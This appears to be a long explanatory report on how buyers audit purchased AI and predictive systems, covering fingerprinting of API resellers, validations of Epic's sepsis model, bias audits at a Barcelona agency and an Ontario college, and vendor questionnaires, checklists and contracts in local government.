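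Of these 24 endpoints, 11 failed the fingerprint test, and another three matched the right model but with unusually large deviations. To check the test's accuracy, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three running the advertised model and three running a substitute. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged the advertised model 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of the substitutions. Gao and colleagues' test had a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent and missed 19 per cent of substitutions.

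The fingerprint test of a model's identity and the benchmark tests of its quality sometimes gave different results. The fingerprint test matched the three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash to that model, one of them only loosely. But on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, those versions averaged 37 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the official version. Another service sold GPT-4o-mini, but its fingerprint looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A buyer who tested only difficult science questions would probably not have noticed, because Qwen2.5-7B scored 43 per cent and the real GPT-4o-mini 45. On competition mathematics they scored 3 and 14 per cent respectively.

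Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a claim about which model is running but doesn't prove it, that a difference in scores doesn't show its cause, and that a pass covers only the period of the test. They don't accuse the operators of intending to deceive. It isn't clear that the audit changed much. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time of writing, but two of those closed during the measurements, and the researchers hadn't contacted any of them.

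All of these tests assume that the system answers test queries in the same way as it answers its users.

Buyers could rely less on statistics if the host cooperated. With *DiFR* (2025), the checker and the provider share a random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, so the checker can compare individual answers with a reference instead of comparing overall patterns. Cai and colleagues favour running the model in a protected area of the processor that can certify which software and weights it has loaded. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced total output by less than 3 per cent, although users waited about 16 per cent longer for the first word. The buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host, and the host has to agree to install the system. A large buyer might get the host to agree, but a city housing office is unlikely to do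 so alone.

### What the office can claim

The table applies to the housing office's tool, provided that the test cases resemble real applications and the system stays the same.

| Claim | Can queries support it? | What the office needs, or what stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The tool gave this wrong answer on this date | Yes | A saved copy of the query and the answer |
| The tool approves one group more often than another | Yes | About 1,570 cases per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point gap |
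| The tool fails no more than about once in 1,000 uses | Yes | 3,000 independent trials without a failure |
| The tool makes the right decisions | Partly | Cases whose correct outcome the office already knows |
| The host runs the model named in the contract | Partly | Running text and a reference to compare it with; close substitutes can pass and honest settings can cause alarms |
| The tool will behave the same way next month | Partly | Repeated tests, with an allowance for the extra false alarms |
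| No severe failure will occur in a million uses | No | Even 3 million clean trials would only limit the rate to about one in a million |
| A filter, and not the model, caused a refusal | No | Access to the separate components |
| The tool refused this applicant for a particular reason | No | Access to the model's internals and the vendor's instructions, and even then the methods are imperfect |
| The developer used suitable data and took reasonable care | No | Training data, documentation and internal test results |

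## Testing a purchased system on the buyer's own records

The imaginary housing office could count approvals and refusals through its text box, but it needed cases with known answers to tell whether the decisions were right. Some buyers have thousands of such cases on file. A hospital's records contain each patient's condition over time, the risk scores a prediction program produced, and whether the patient later became seriously ill. Staff can compare the scores with the outcomes without seeing the program's code, which is called local validation. The history of one widely used sepsis model provides an example.

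### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure that a patient is developing it. In 2021, 56 per cent of US hospitals and health systems used software from Epic, which offered a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on records from the university's health system, an Epic customer, and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7 per cent.

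The team measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest, using the standard statistic, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model was also poorly calibrated, meaning the risks it predicted didn't match how often sepsis occurred.

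The effect on staff depends on the score that triggers an alert. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of all cases. Healthcare Innovation reported that if staff had rechecked patients at every high score, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one with sepsis in the next four hours.

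Most of the 843 correct alerts would have added little, because doctors gave those patients antibiotics in time anyway. Only 183 were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics, and the model flagged about 38 stays for every such patient it identified.

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. It dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so flagging sepsis that a doctor had already begun to treat could count as a successful prediction. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Epic had measured how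 well the model agreed with clinicians, but the hospital needed to know whether it would find patients they had missed.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted at length in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. It said a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, and that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about alerts, but a higher threshold would have added to the 1,709 missed cases. It also wouldn't have changed the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account.

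Epic argued more convincingly that the model might have brought the 183 patients to a doctor's attention sooner. It also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the model with a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Patient survival matters more than any AUC, and the Michigan study didn't measure it. But the reduction in this one health system could have had other causes, such as a wider campaign against sepsis.

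### Later tests and a new version

The original model's results varied greatly between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, close to Michigan's result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports individual results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

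Epic released a second version in November 2022 and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained this version on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 patient visits from the period just after each one switched over, with the old model running silently in the background for comparison. Wong and a co-author, Singh, had also worked on the 2021 study.

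The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's figures were about right. The table shows how much the sites still differed when each set its alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the test.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
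|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer sepsis cases than it did at 14. The model did best where more patients developed sepsis in the emergency department, and worst at the two specialist centres, whose patients tended to be sicker and stayed longer. A hospital can't tell from a vendor's average how well the model will perform on its own patients.

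The last row of the table also matters. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the test excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60 per cent of the remaining cases means catching only about 42 per cent of all cases.

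The results also depend on how cases are counted. The AUCs in the table treat each visit as a single case. When Wong and colleagues judged each 15-minute score separately, by whether sepsis followed at any time during the stay, Emory's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.76. Across the four systems, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. A vendor and a hospital could therefore quote very different figures for the same model and both be correct.

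### Why this works without the model's internals

The hospital had the inputs, predictions and outcomes, which are enough to measure how often predictions are right. The test cases were the hospital's real patients, so nobody had to guess which inputs to try. There were so many stays that the 95 per cent confidence interval for Michigan's AUC ran only from 0.62 to 0.64. To explain the poor result, however, the team also had to know how Epic had defined sepsis, which isn't in any patient's record.

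Local validation is much harder when outcomes arrive late. A college that scores students when they enrol may wait years to learn who graduates, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. Other outcomes never appear, such as how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The sepsis records also miss some outcomes, because Wong and colleagues' definition required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. It therefore excluded patients with sepsis whom doctors never treated, who are the patients it is most important for an early warning to identify.

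Acting on a prediction can also alter the outcome. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for a reason other than infection. That patient could then meet the definition of sepsis, which would make the alert look correct. Early treatment could also prevent organ damage and make a correct alert look false.

A hospital can avoid both problems by running a new model silently for a while, recording its scores without showing them to staff. The four health systems couldn't run both versions silently because they relied on the alerts for patient care. Instead, they compared the rate of sepsis with that of earlier years and found no significant change. They had also used alerts from the old model before the switch, so doctors had less reason to change their habits. Both facts make a large distortion less likely but don't rule one out.

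### How many hospitals test their models

In January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues published one of the first national analyses of hospitals' use of predictive models in *Health Affairs*, using a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65 per cent used such models. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 61 per cent of those hospitals had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than hospitals that used a model from their record-software vendor. Yet hospitals that buy a model have more reason to test it, because they know less about how it was made.

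The 2024 survey showed some improvement. The table shows what share of hospitals with predictive models had tested all or most of them on their own data. The figures come from ONC, the federal office for health information technology.

| Hospitals | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
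| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |
| Customers of the leading record-software vendor | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Customers of other vendors | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

Almost all of the gain in accuracy testing came from hospitals that were already ahead. Independent hospitals, which are less likely to have data scientists, made no progress. A hospital with fewer than 25 beds may also see too few sepsis cases in a year to measure a model's miss rate with any precision. Hospitals this small would probably do better to pool their records with similar hospitals than to test alone.

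These figures may overstate how much testing hospitals do. Only about half of those invited responded in 2024, and the respondent was usually the person in charge of the technology. The accuracy question also didn't distinguish a single check from a thorough test. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey to count how many hospitals combined three practices: testing most of their models for accuracy, testing most for bias, and monitoring most after deployment. About 47 per cent of hospitals with models did all three and 33 per cent did none.

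Generative AI, which produces text instead of a risk score, has since spread quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI and 69 per cent used predictive AI. The most common use of generative AI was drafting notes from recordings of appointments. A draft note has no later outcome to compare it with, so someone has to read it against the recording, which takes much more labour than matching scores to diagnoses. According to Everson and colleagues, 40 per cent of the hospitals that followed all three practices were already using generative AI in 2024, compared with 61 per cent of those that followed just one.

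### An employment agency's shortlists

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, review the profiles it returns and send employers a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the whole process for bias, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. A European Union research project funded the work, and the agency cooperated.

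Hiring looked fair overall. Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Analysts shortlisted women slightly more often than men for part-time jobs, but for full-time jobs they shortlisted 9.0 per cent of women and 11.9 per cent of men. The ratio of these rates is 0.76, below the 0.80 that US practitioners commonly treat as a warning sign. There was no gap for jobs paying less than €15,000, but the ratio was 0.79 for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000. In 15 of 20 sectors, the agency also matched women to lower-paid vacancies than it did men.

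The smaller groups are harder to judge. Analysts shortlisted 3.5 per cent of non-binary candidates and 11.9 per cent of men, but the first figure comes from only 285 records, or about ten shortlistings. The audit also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077 per cent of the 242 candidates from outside the EU to employers, which would be less than one person, so these two figures are inconsistent. The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach older people or filtered them out, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

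Galdón-Clavell could measure who advanced at most stages but couldn't judge who deserved to, because the data lacked candidates' qualifications, skills and experience. Nearly a quarter of the records also lacked gender. The agency didn't systematically collect results from employers after it sent a shortlist, so the reassuring hiring figure is based on some of the weakest data. TalentClue gave neither the agency nor the auditor its matching rules or the results of any fairness tests. The audit therefore couldn't separate the effects of the platform from those of the analysts or the pool of candidates.

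Vendor secrecy explains only part of this, because the agency also kept no record of the search terms its analysts used, whether they filtered by age or sex (the platform allows both), or why they rejected a candidate. It could start recording all of these without TalentClue's permission. The audit recommends that the agency record search terms and analysts' decisions, and that purchasing rules require access to the vendor's documentation and test results. It doesn't report that the agency has made any of these changes.

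The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, but the audit found no record of a deliberate intervention. Overall shortlisting rates halved over the same period, from about 18 to 9 per cent, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy. That fall alone would have cut the gap only to about 3 points, so something else probably changed. Galdón-Clavell sees this as a reason for continuous monitoring instead of occasional audits. Her conclusion is sensible, though her employer, Eticas, carries out audits and the paper proposes a role for outside firms in the monitoring.

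### A college adjusts its student warnings

A buyer that finds a disparity but can't open the model to remove it can still adjust the model's scores afterwards. *Fairness Theatre* tested six ways of doing this for an early-warning system that predicts at enrolment which students will not complete their programme, so that advisers can offer them help. The researchers had 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They couldn't experiment on the college's own system, so they built a replica from its data and treated the replica as a sealed product.

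Before the six adjustments, the replica predicted success for 92 per cent of international students and 76 per cent of domestic ones. Among students who later left or failed, it wrongly predicted success for 56 per cent of the international students and 44 per cent of the domestic ones, so advisers would not have contacted them. The researchers applied each adjustment separately for age, gender and residency, and measured the results on 42,138 records they had set aside.

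Some methods had almost no effect; one that fitted a separate correction for each group changed 23 predictions for age and none for gender or residency. Another brought the groups' rates close together, but only by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term, far too many for the flags to help advisers decide whom to contact first.

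The most troubling method made the model almost equally good at recognising successful men and successful women by predicting success for many more students of both sexes. The system then missed 84 per cent of struggling women, up from 56 per cent, and 73 per cent of struggling men, up from 41 per cent. The researchers call it "fairness theatre" when the figures on the college's dashboard improve while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

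The researchers had set up two methods to help whichever group was smaller. For residency, that was international students, whose predictions were already more favourable, so both methods widened the gap. When the researchers reran them to help the group with the less favourable predictions, one method changed nothing. The other narrowed the gap from 16 points to about 9, but the system then missed 50 per cent of struggling domestic students, up from 44 per cent.

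No adjustment could have satisfied every definition of fairness. If groups succeed at different rates, it is mathematically impossible to make the scores equally reliable for each group, equalise the error rates and flag the same share of each group all at once, even with access to the model's internals. The study didn't compare the six methods with corrections made inside the model, so it can't show how much the lack of access affected the results. Two of the worst results came from the researchers' rule about which group to help, and a college that knows its students could choose a better one.

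The replica may also make different errors from the vendor's system, and the researchers had no figures from the live system to compare it with. The college's outcome data count a transfer to another institution as a failure. The researchers also lacked records of which past students had received help, so some of the recorded successes may be students who would have failed without an earlier warning. A college could use these data to measure unequal error rates years later, but not to find out what caused them.

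### Repairing what a test finds

A hospital with a poor sepsis model has more options than the college. It can change the alert threshold, suppress repeat alerts for eight hours, have a nurse check each flagged patient, or switch the model off. The first three can make the alerts easier to manage, but they don't make the model better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. Hospitals had to wait for Epic to do that. Version 2 addressed the main criticisms of the original, although this doesn't prove that the criticisms prompted the new version. Hospitals can now also do a small part of the improvement themselves by adjusting the model to their own patients.

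*Fairness Theatre* recommends contracts that give the institution a right to retrain the model when its circumstances change and a remedy when disparities exceed an agreed limit, though a single college may lack the bargaining power to get them. A better model helps only the customers who install it. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

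## Vendor questionnaires and purchasing rules in local government

When a city signs a contract for a chatbot or a camera system, it usually has nothing comparable to the past patient records that hospitals can use to check a model, so it depends on what the vendor tells it. City governments have started to use questionnaires, checklists and special contract terms to get better information. These help only if somebody reviews the purchase, and city staff often start using AI without any review.

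### How AI gets into a city

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in technology or innovation departments. The researchers found them through personal contacts, since some officials are wary of academics they don't know. As a result, the study overrepresents large cities, and the researchers say most local governments probably work differently.

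All seven cities already used AI from outside vendors. Between them they had licence plate readers, gunshot detectors, chatbots and software for planning school bus routes. Five of the seven couldn't build AI themselves. One employee told the researchers that the city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues in the same city said it had.

A full purchase gives staff several chances to ask questions. In one city, ten employees scored every bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then chose the top three vendors for a live demonstration. IT staff may also review the software for security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other systems. But in ordinary reviews, they tend to assume that software does what its programmers intended, so they rarely check whether a model trained on one population works on another.

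Staff can also get AI without going through the full purchasing process, because city rules let employees spend up to a certain amount at their own discretion. A purchasing director explained that these thresholds are meant to sort projects by risk, using price as the measure. Price is a poor measure of risk for AI, which can be very cheap. One city piloted a generative AI tool for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor, which could then have used it to improve its models.

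Cities can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, often without changing the terms. Vendors add AI features to software that a city already uses, and companies, universities and foundations sometimes give AI away.

The data company Palantir gave the New Orleans Police Department predictive policing software, which the department used to decide where to send officers. Because the software was what Palantir called a "philanthropic gift", it cost the city nothing and stayed below any spending threshold. The public learned about it in 2018, and civil rights groups warned that it could be racially biased. In their essay on accountable AI, Johnson and colleagues ask who approved the software and why the public didn't know. A different purchasing rule might have revealed it earlier. One of the seven cities in the interview study centrally reviews anything that involves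 a company, including gifts, because even a gift comes with a contract and a description of the work.

Similar gaps exist in other countries. For *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024), Zick, Kortz and colleagues spoke to officials who had seen such checklists in use in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. One city had hired a vendor to film parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood and analyse the footage with AI. The project covered a single square, so it cost too little to trigger the full purchasing process. An official also described a case management system for welfare claims that used AI to set the order of cases. Nobody had planned for AI when the purchase began, so the checks for AI never applied.

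*It's Just a Wild, Wild West* (2026), by Hudig, Kallina and Singh, draws on interviews with 16 people in Britain and the EU. OwnYourAI's summary of the study, *Enterprise AI Analysis*, describes AI that arrives through software updates or inside products such as vehicles and traffic lights. It also describes pilot projects that stay under the spending threshold and continue indefinitely.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches governments outside the formal purchasing process. They may well be right, but they didn't count purchases, and 19 interviews can't give a reliable estimate of the share. Their conclusion is consistent with polling cited by the Open Contracting Partnership (2025), in which more than 60 per cent of public servants had experimented with AI and only 35 per cent had received any guidance.

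Three of the seven US cities have set up a separate AI review, run by IT staff, which can also cover free and cheap tools. One built the review into the online system that handles all its purchases, so staff are fairly confident of catching any AI the city acquires. Few of the other cities have such a central system. In one, departments such as the police can buy technology without consulting IT.

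### What staff can find out from vendors

Even when staff review a purchase, they may not know what to ask. One team dealing with a chatbot vendor didn't consider that the bot might give wrong answers, and the subject never came up. New York's MyCity chatbot has given users wrong answers, which shows why buyers should discuss this risk with vendors.

Staff who did ask often got no information. Vendors cited intellectual property and left parts of tenders unanswered. They predictably refused to share model weights or training data, but some also refused to say whether the training data contained copyrighted material, whether they would train their models on the city's data, or how accurate the system was for different demographic groups. Disclosing accuracy by group would reveal very little about how a product works, and a city needs those figures to judge whether the product treats residents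 equally.

Other staff got answers they couldn't use. A privacy manager the researchers call Jennifer described asking vendors for their R-squared value, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, but her department didn't know what value would be good enough. Reform groups have deliberately left such thresholds to each city. Vendors also test on their own private data, so staff can't easily compare products.

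Trying the product first would help, but the cities couldn't use systems behind a vendor's paywall until they signed a contract. After a system's harms came to light, several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that the contract entitled it to five support calls. Other vendors failed to train staff adequately, withheld data about residents from the city, or wouldn't let it opt out of new AI features.

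Some cities pay consultants for advice, which may be the only option for a city with no experts of its own. However, the University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, a policy briefing about British public buyers, warns that relying too heavily on consultants worsens regulatory risks.

### The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet

A city that doesn't know what to ask AI vendors can use the free templates that the GovAI Coalition, led by the city of San José in California, published in March 2024. The coalition then had more than 150 local, county and state agencies as members, according to a Carnegie Endowment publication (2024) co-written by someone who worked for San José. It has since grown to more than 600 public bodies.

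The coalition's best-known template is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for vendors. The questions cover topics including the system's training data, how the vendor measures performance, the current results, and the conditions in which the system works badly. The coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of completed forms, which also serves as a marketplace. In practice, a vendor has to submit a form to join the coalition or sell to its members. Some cities have copied the questions into their tenders. The vendor supplies all the answers, so the FactSheet is a first-party check made at a buyer's request.

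The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete. It leaves each government to judge the quality of the answers, the task Jennifer's department found so hard.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied how well the form works. It draws on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from government, and on an analysis of 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers scored each form separately and then settled their disagreements. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, on which 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 partial information and 3 substantive information.

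Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score on that question. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, ten the middle score and seven the top score. One vendor said only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". Another mentioned "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which could describe the training data of almost any language model. Even in the middle group, vendors rarely said which places or people the data came from. One vendor had trained a tool for reviewing building permits on past project files from several municipalities but didn't name them, so a city couldn't tell whether any of those places were similar to it.

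The answers about performance were worse. Twenty-one forms contained no results, and 18 of those referred to a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. No form got the top score. Some vendors reported figures that would interest a buyer but don't measure quality, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which doesn't show whether a police or inspection report is correct.

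The vendor of a chatbot for city staff gave one of the better answers. It defined precision as giving answers that are correct and address the question, and reported a current score of 79.5 per cent against a target of 90. This is useful and candid, but the buyer also needs to know how many questions the vendor used. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way with 200 questions and about 2 points with 2,000. The buyer should also know who wrote the questions, who judged the answers and, as the MyCity figures showed, which total the vendor divided by to get the score.

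The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether it was true. Kuehnert and colleagues didn't test the products, so a vendor that invented a detailed evaluation could have scored 3. The sample also leans towards vendors willing to fill in a public form, and others may disclose even less. But some vendors may privately tell a serious customer things they wouldn't publish.

### Why vendors disclose so little

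Vendors said in the interviews that they expect anything they write to a government to become public, through the registry or a public records request, and that they worry competitors will read it. One was unwilling to describe its methods because "that's our edge". Small firms without lawyers were especially nervous about public records laws.

Many vendors also lack the information because they build their products on models from companies such as OpenAI, and don't know what data those companies used or on what terms they licensed it. Some suggested replacing part of the form with a standard list of common models, since, as one put it, "everyone is using GPT".

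These reasons explain missing details about training data and prompts better than they explain missing test results. A vendor that builds on someone else's model can't describe the original training data, but it can still test its own product. Competitors could copy a vendor's prompts, but they would learn little from its error rate. Vendors probably omit test results more for marketing reasons. Several told the researchers that they saw the form as a chance to stand out, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". In a public marketplace, a vendor that reports 79.5 per cent accuracy may look worse than one that writes only "high accuracy", so vendors that answer candidly can be at a disadvantage.

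Some buyers don't demand more from vendors. A finance specialist in a small city said they didn't care about the programming, only about how the product solved the problem. That attitude is reasonable for most software, but buyers can only tell whether an AI product solves the problem by checking how often it gets things wrong.

Kuehnert and colleagues think the FactSheet works as the start of a conversation, but that both its critics and its supporters expect too much of it as a test of quality. They don't conclude that cities should drop it. One vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case", so a city could describe its own use and ask again. Another wrote that it dealt with bias through mandatory human review, so the city could ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. A privacy specialist recalled a vendor that answered imperfectly but honestly because it trusted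 the city not to use the answers against it, and the two sides kept working on the system. In *New research*, a newsletter about the study, techbetter says more bluntly that such documents should build trust and are "not quality assessment".

This is a sensible defence of an inexpensive form, but a useful conversation needs somebody at the city who knows what to ask next, and many cities turned to the form because they had nobody like that. Kuehnert and colleagues accept that cities also need other checks, such as independent audits, trial runs and their own tests, and they advise the coalition not to award any mark of quality based on FactSheet answers alone. They volunteered in the coalition and worked with its leaders on the study, which might have made them generous, but their scores aren't flattering.

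### Checklists in Canada and Brazil

In Canada and Brazil, the agency buying an AI system fills in the form, and its staff are supposed to assess the system before they acquire it. Canada's federal government has its own rule for this, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Brazil has used *AI Procurement in a Box*, a World Economic Forum template that any government can adapt.

Zick and colleagues found few gaps in the topics that these checklists cover. The checklists are hard for a non-expert to apply, though. Canada's directive requires tests for "unintended data biases", and the Forum's template calls for a log of the system's development so that somebody could audit it from end to end. A purchasing officer still has to decide which tests are enough and what the log should contain.

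Zick and colleagues use the example of a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Suppose it makes 100 predictions for each of two groups, with these invented results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 80 | 80 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 20 | 0 |
| Wrongly labelled low risk | 0 | 20 |

The program is 80 per cent accurate for both groups, and a vendor could present that as proof that it had tested for bias. But the program's mistakes always make Black defendants look more dangerous than they are and white defendants less dangerous. An expert would ask for the two kinds of error separately, but a purchasing officer with a checklist might see the equal accuracy figures and mark the requirement as met.

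A measure can also mislead when the program predicts the wrong thing. If a hospital treats past health care use as a proxy for how ill people are, a model may predict that use accurately for every group and still lead the hospital to give too little help to people who had trouble seeing a doctor.

Zick and colleagues asked a Harvard research group to find ways a vendor could satisfy the wording of the Forum's template while defeating its purpose. Most of the tricks relied on reading a requirement narrowly. A vendor could claim that its algorithm was too complex to explain, even where a simple model would be just as accurate. For a program that decides who gets a vaccine first, it could report the age, sex and race of the people in its data but omit how many had weak immune systems or worked on the front line. The exercise was hypothetical, so it doesn't show that vendors behave this way,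 and the vague FactSheet answers suggest that many wouldn't need such tricks.

Both checklists recommend monitoring after the purchase, but neither specifies what to measure or how often. Zick and colleagues point out that a system can get worse even if nobody changes it. For example, a program trained on older patients' scans may make more mistakes if doctors start screening younger people for cancer. Both checklists also call for a human to take part in high-risk decisions, although research shows that people tend to rely too much on a computer's recommendation.

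Vendors have a reason to make their products look good on a FactSheet. In some places, agencies fill in their own checklists and report the characteristics that determine a system's risk level. Because a higher level means more work, they have a reason to make the system look harmless. Some agencies didn't know the checklists existed. A bigger gap in Brazil was that the checklist applied only to purchases, while the government built most of its AI in-house.

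Some of the governments had expert units to help agencies with this. Staff in these units had to work hard to persuade agencies to consult them. They could handle the work partly because agencies were buying only a few AI systems a year as of early 2024, and the approach would be hard to sustain with many more purchases. Zick and colleagues also want governments to publish far more, so that outsiders can catch problems the experts miss. A public list of systems isn't enough if it leaves out how they perform.

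### Six practices from Britain and the EU

British councils have plenty of advice on buying AI, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Spending wisely* (2024) judged it insufficient and called for a national taskforce to help councils work together. Hudig, Kallina and Singh also found a lack of clear guidance, along with overworked purchasing staff, powerful vendors and systems that are expensive to leave. They propose six practices, which the table shows alongside some of the measures OwnYourAI lists.

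| Practice | What it could involve |
|---|---|
| Be clear about aims and how to meet them | A central statement of what AI the government wants, with practical guidance and contract clauses for AI |
| Share knowledge | Libraries of good and bad experiences, joint purchases by groups of buyers |
| Prepare staff and workplace culture | Teams with mixed expertise, training in how to question vendors' offers |
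| Define the problem before choosing a solution | Early talks with the people concerned, discussions with vendors that include small firms |
| Consider how systems fit together and reuse them | A record of existing systems, open-source software, rules on who owns the data |
| Control quality from start to finish | Standards in the tender, impact assessments before and after the award, contracts that allow changes and an exit |

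Joint purchasing looks the most promising of these for small cities. A town of 20,000 people can't make a large software company disclose its error rates, but 50 such towns buying together might. They could also share the cost of an expert. In the US, a government can already use another government's contract, a practice called piggybacking, but it usually has no say in the terms, so it inherits any mistakes in them.

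The six practices are recommendations that the study didn't test. Most of the 16 interviewees were advisers, researchers, lawyers or former officials, and only one worked in a city administration. *It's Just a Wild, Wild West*, CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, quotes the researchers' caution that their findings are "not statistically generalisable".

### What the contracts contain

A vendor's answer on a form is easier to enforce if the contract repeats it. The GovAI Coalition therefore also publishes a Vendor Agreement, which a city can attach to its usual contract. It requires vendors to plan for AI incidents, fix any that occur and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. Most cities in the interview study planned to use only the parts they considered most important. Purchases made by card or through another government's contract usually include none of it.

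The Federation of American Scientists analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 per cent of the provisions were boilerplate. Another 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency, 3.0 per cent with cybersecurity, and 2.4 per cent with fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts last ten years or more, so a state that leaves out a provision may have to wait a long time to add it.

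These are state contracts, and cities may do better or worse. The percentages also give every provision equal weight, although one clause that lets a city test the system every month and stop paying if it fails would be worth more than ten that commit the vendor to fairness in general. Some boilerplate is useful too, since a standard right to end the contract also applies to a bad AI system. Even so, the figures suggest that states mostly buy AI on the terms they use for everything else.

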